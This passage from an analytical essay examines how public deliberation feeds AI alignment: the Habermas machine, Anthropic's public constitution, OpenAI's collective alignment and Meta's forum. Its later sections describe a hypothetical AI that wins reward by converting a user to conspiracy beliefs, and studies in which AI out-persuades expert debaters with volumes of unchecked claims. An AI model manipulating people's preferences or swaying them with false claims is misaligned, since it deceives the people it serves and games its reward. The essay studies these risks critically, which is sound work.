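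This failure probably matters less here than in an ordinary committee. Members never address one another and can persuade each other only through the group statement, so they can't tell whose mind they are changing. They therefore have little reason to withhold an argument for fear that it will backfire.

The machine satisfies weak Pareto when members rank the statements themselves, because a statement cannot win if everybody prefers another one on the ballot. But the machine discards most drafts before that vote, using rankings predicted by a reward model. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that it infers members' preferences instead of asking for them. If the reward model misjudges several people, it can eliminate a draft that all five members would have preferred. Members can object to the statement they get, but they can't ask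 for the discarded draft because they don't know it exists.

The machine formally satisfies equality, because every member has one vote in both the simulated election and the real one. It also treats minorities better than equal votes alone might suggest. The researchers measured numerically where each text stood between the two sides, and found that first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the average minority's 29% share of the group. Revised statements gave them 0.36, probably because the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority criticises it, and the machine revises it in response.

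This correction could reward exaggeration, because members might overstate their dissatisfaction to gain more influence over the revised statement. An earlier version of the system was more vulnerable to exaggeration because it compared how strongly members liked each statement. In one setting it considered only the most dissatisfied member. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that such methods may be easier to exploit by overstating likes and dislikes. Rankings limit this problem in the vote, but members can still exaggerate in their written criticisms.

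According to the same article, the voting rule could be changed to amplify minority voices. That flexibility is useful, but it gives whoever runs the machine some power over the outcome, and members who see only the winning statement would find it hard to notice when that power is used.

A majority-based rule may also be a poor way to find common ground. If three of five members rank a draft first and the other two rank it last of sixteen, the Schulze method selects it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) suggests using the *proportional veto core* instead, which lets any set of members rule out a share of the options roughly equal to their share of the group. The two dissenting members could then block six of the sixteen drafts, including this one. That seems closer to what people mean by common ground. The theorem still applies, though, because the proportional veto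 core also excludes any draft that all members rank below the same alternative.

Others doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not think that discussion should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer this kind of worry by saying that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement. This defends the statements well, but it doesn't explain why members' own positions also converged.

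### What companies do with public input

Companies that consult the public about their models' behaviour have mostly not asked people to deliberate.

| Project | Participants | Did they discuss? | How the result is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 | No, they voted and proposed statements | A formula selects statements that pass moderation |
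| Collective alignment, OpenAI | About 1,000 | No, they ranked responses alone | OpenAI's staff decide |
| Forum on AI agents, six companies | 503 | Yes | The companies treat it as consultation |

**The public constitution.** Anthropic trains its models partly on a *constitution*, a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which a sample of US adults helped write one. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. A model trained on the resulting constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

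Huang and colleagues call Polis a platform for online deliberation, but in this process it worked more like an open-ended survey. Participants could read statements but didn't exchange reasons about them. The process also collected votes only once, so if participants later changed their minds, the constitution and the model trained on it would stay the same.

The organisers selected statements by *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted participants into two groups by how similarly they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.72 and just miss the cut-off.

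The share of a group that agrees with a statement can't exceed 1, so a statement needs the agreement of at least 72% of each group to pass the filter, and either group can block it. This is more demanding than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests when it describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority. The filter resembles the rule that keeps a default unless everyone agrees, except that it requires less than unanimity and the default is to leave the principle out.

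Unlike that rule, the filter can react badly to persuasion. Suppose each group has 100 members, and 95 in the first and 80 in the second agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so it passes. Members of the first group then persuade 20 of those 80 on other matters, and the software moves the 20 to the first group. The shares who agree are now 115 out of 120 and 60 out of 80, and the score falls to 0.719. The statement drops out, though nobody has changed their mind about it. In judgement aggregation terms, the filter violates independence. The persuaders may still gain overall, because they have won support for other statements.

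The organisers' choices also affect the result. They removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. They also set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The team had practical reasons for both decisions and disclosed them, but the process can leave out a principle that every participant would have endorsed, so moderation in effect relaxes weak Pareto.

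OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed around 1,000 people in 19 countries about the *Model Spec*, the document OpenAI publishes on how its models should behave. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

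Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The deliberation took place among staff after the public had given its rankings, which reverses the order of "first talk, then vote". The public had no chance to respond to the staff's reasons, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants.

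OpenAI's final say relaxes a different axiom depending on who counts as a member. If only the participants count, it relaxes weak Pareto, because OpenAI can keep its existing rule even if all of them prefer another. If OpenAI counts too, the participants' agreement alone is not unanimous, so weak Pareto still holds. But OpenAI is then a member with the final say on every proposal, which No Universal Vetoer is meant to prevent.

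OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping this power. Participants judged single conversations and were not asked to consider, for instance, whether a permissive rule would enable large-scale political manipulation. But they could have considered such risks if someone had explained them. OpenAI itself says that better methods would need to give people more context and more time to deliberate. Showing participants the staff's objections in a second round would test whether they still disagreed with the staff once they had the same information.

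Deliberative Polls include the discussion that these two projects lack, but they have no rule for turning its results into decisions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what the company learned, such as that people want to know when they are dealing with an agent, but does not announce any change to Meta's products. Without a rule, there is nothing to test against NNRD. A participant who persuades the whole forum still can't tell what difference that will make, which is the futility Adachi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

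### Did people respond to reasons?

A developer that gives more weight to considered views needs to know why people changed their minds, which NNRD leaves out. The cause may have been a good argument, pressure to conform, or skilful wording.

The Habermas machine's design removes some sources of pressure. Members write in private, so nobody sees who still disagrees. Groups that only saw each other's opinions did not converge, which suggests that people were not simply joining the majority. However, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants, and the virtual assembly left out the expert testimony that a normal citizens' assembly would hear. Members could get new facts only from what other members wrote.

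In two thirds of rounds, members said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, but they reported moving closer to the group in fewer than a third. Many people apparently found that the machine had put a view they already held into better words. This is harmless, but it means high approval of a statement is not evidence that discussion changed anyone's mind.

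Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine had pushed people towards one side. Groups that saw more statements leaning one way were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is reassuring about obvious bias but weaker evidence against persuasion, because the measure records which side a statement favours, not how convincing it is. A statement in the middle can still move people if it presents one side's case more skilfully.

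Delegating deliberation to AI would make it even harder to tell why a judgement changed. *Habermolt* (2026) says that mediators like the Habermas machine save time for organisers but not for participants, who must still read, write and return. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. If two representatives then reached agreement, the people they represent might not have changed their minds, and might not do so even if they heard the same arguments.

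### When the system can change what people want

An AI system trained to satisfy people can succeed by changing what satisfies them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, how a person evaluates outcomes can change over time, partly because of what the system does.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If designers score each step by what Bob wants at that moment, the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him a theory, because he does not want to see it. But seeing it makes him a believer, and from then on he values each one at +100. Over three steps, the system earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points. The best policy under this scoring, for any period longer than two steps, is to convert him.

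Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out believing in conspiracy theories, the system will keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All of them either encourage influence that people would not want or are so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

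This dilemma also applies to collective feedback. A developer that collects votes once and never updates them, as in the public constitution, holds people to their earlier views, while one that keeps updating on their latest views gives its system an incentive to influence them. The Habermas machine falls between these cases. Within a round, it selects drafts by predicting approval from what members have already written, so a draft's score doesn't depend on whether it would change their minds. But the researchers trained its drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly after reading them. If some of those statements were rated highly because they persuaded people, the training would have favoured persuasive writing as well as faithful summaries. The experiments don't distinguish the effect of persuasion on ratings from the effect of faithful summary.

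### AI that out-argues people

The concern is more pressing now that AI systems persuade better than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

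The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

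The advantage came largely from volume. AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making more false ones. This is a serious problem for any process that treats opinions after discussion as better informed. A forum might remedy it by capping the length and speed of AI messages. The Habermas machine already comes close to this, because members read a few statements of about 126 words rather than a rapid stream of claims.

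How much this threatens a group decision depends on the voting rule. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Suppose 20 members of a group of 100 support a proposal and the other 80 each have one such conversation.

| | Supporters | Majority vote | Default unless unanimous | Chance under random dictatorship |
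|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | fails | fails | 20% |
| After human persuasion | 39 to 47 | fails | fails | 39% to 47% |
| After AI persuasion | 58 | passes | fails | 58% |

The calculation assumes that nobody argues the other side, which would rarely be true in a real forum. It still shows that the NNRD axiom gives no reason to prefer any of the three methods when there are only two options, because none of them ever harms a persuader in that case. The default rule's resistance to change is a defect when discussion is honest, but a safeguard here.

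The results also depend on when opinions are measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A vote held straight after the conversations would have recorded changes that mostly did not last. A developer that plans to train a model on views formed in discussion could ask participants again some months later and give less weight to changes that have disappeared, although some of those changes may have had good reasons, since people also forget sound arguments. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions only at the end of each session, so it is unknown how much of the convergence they found would last.
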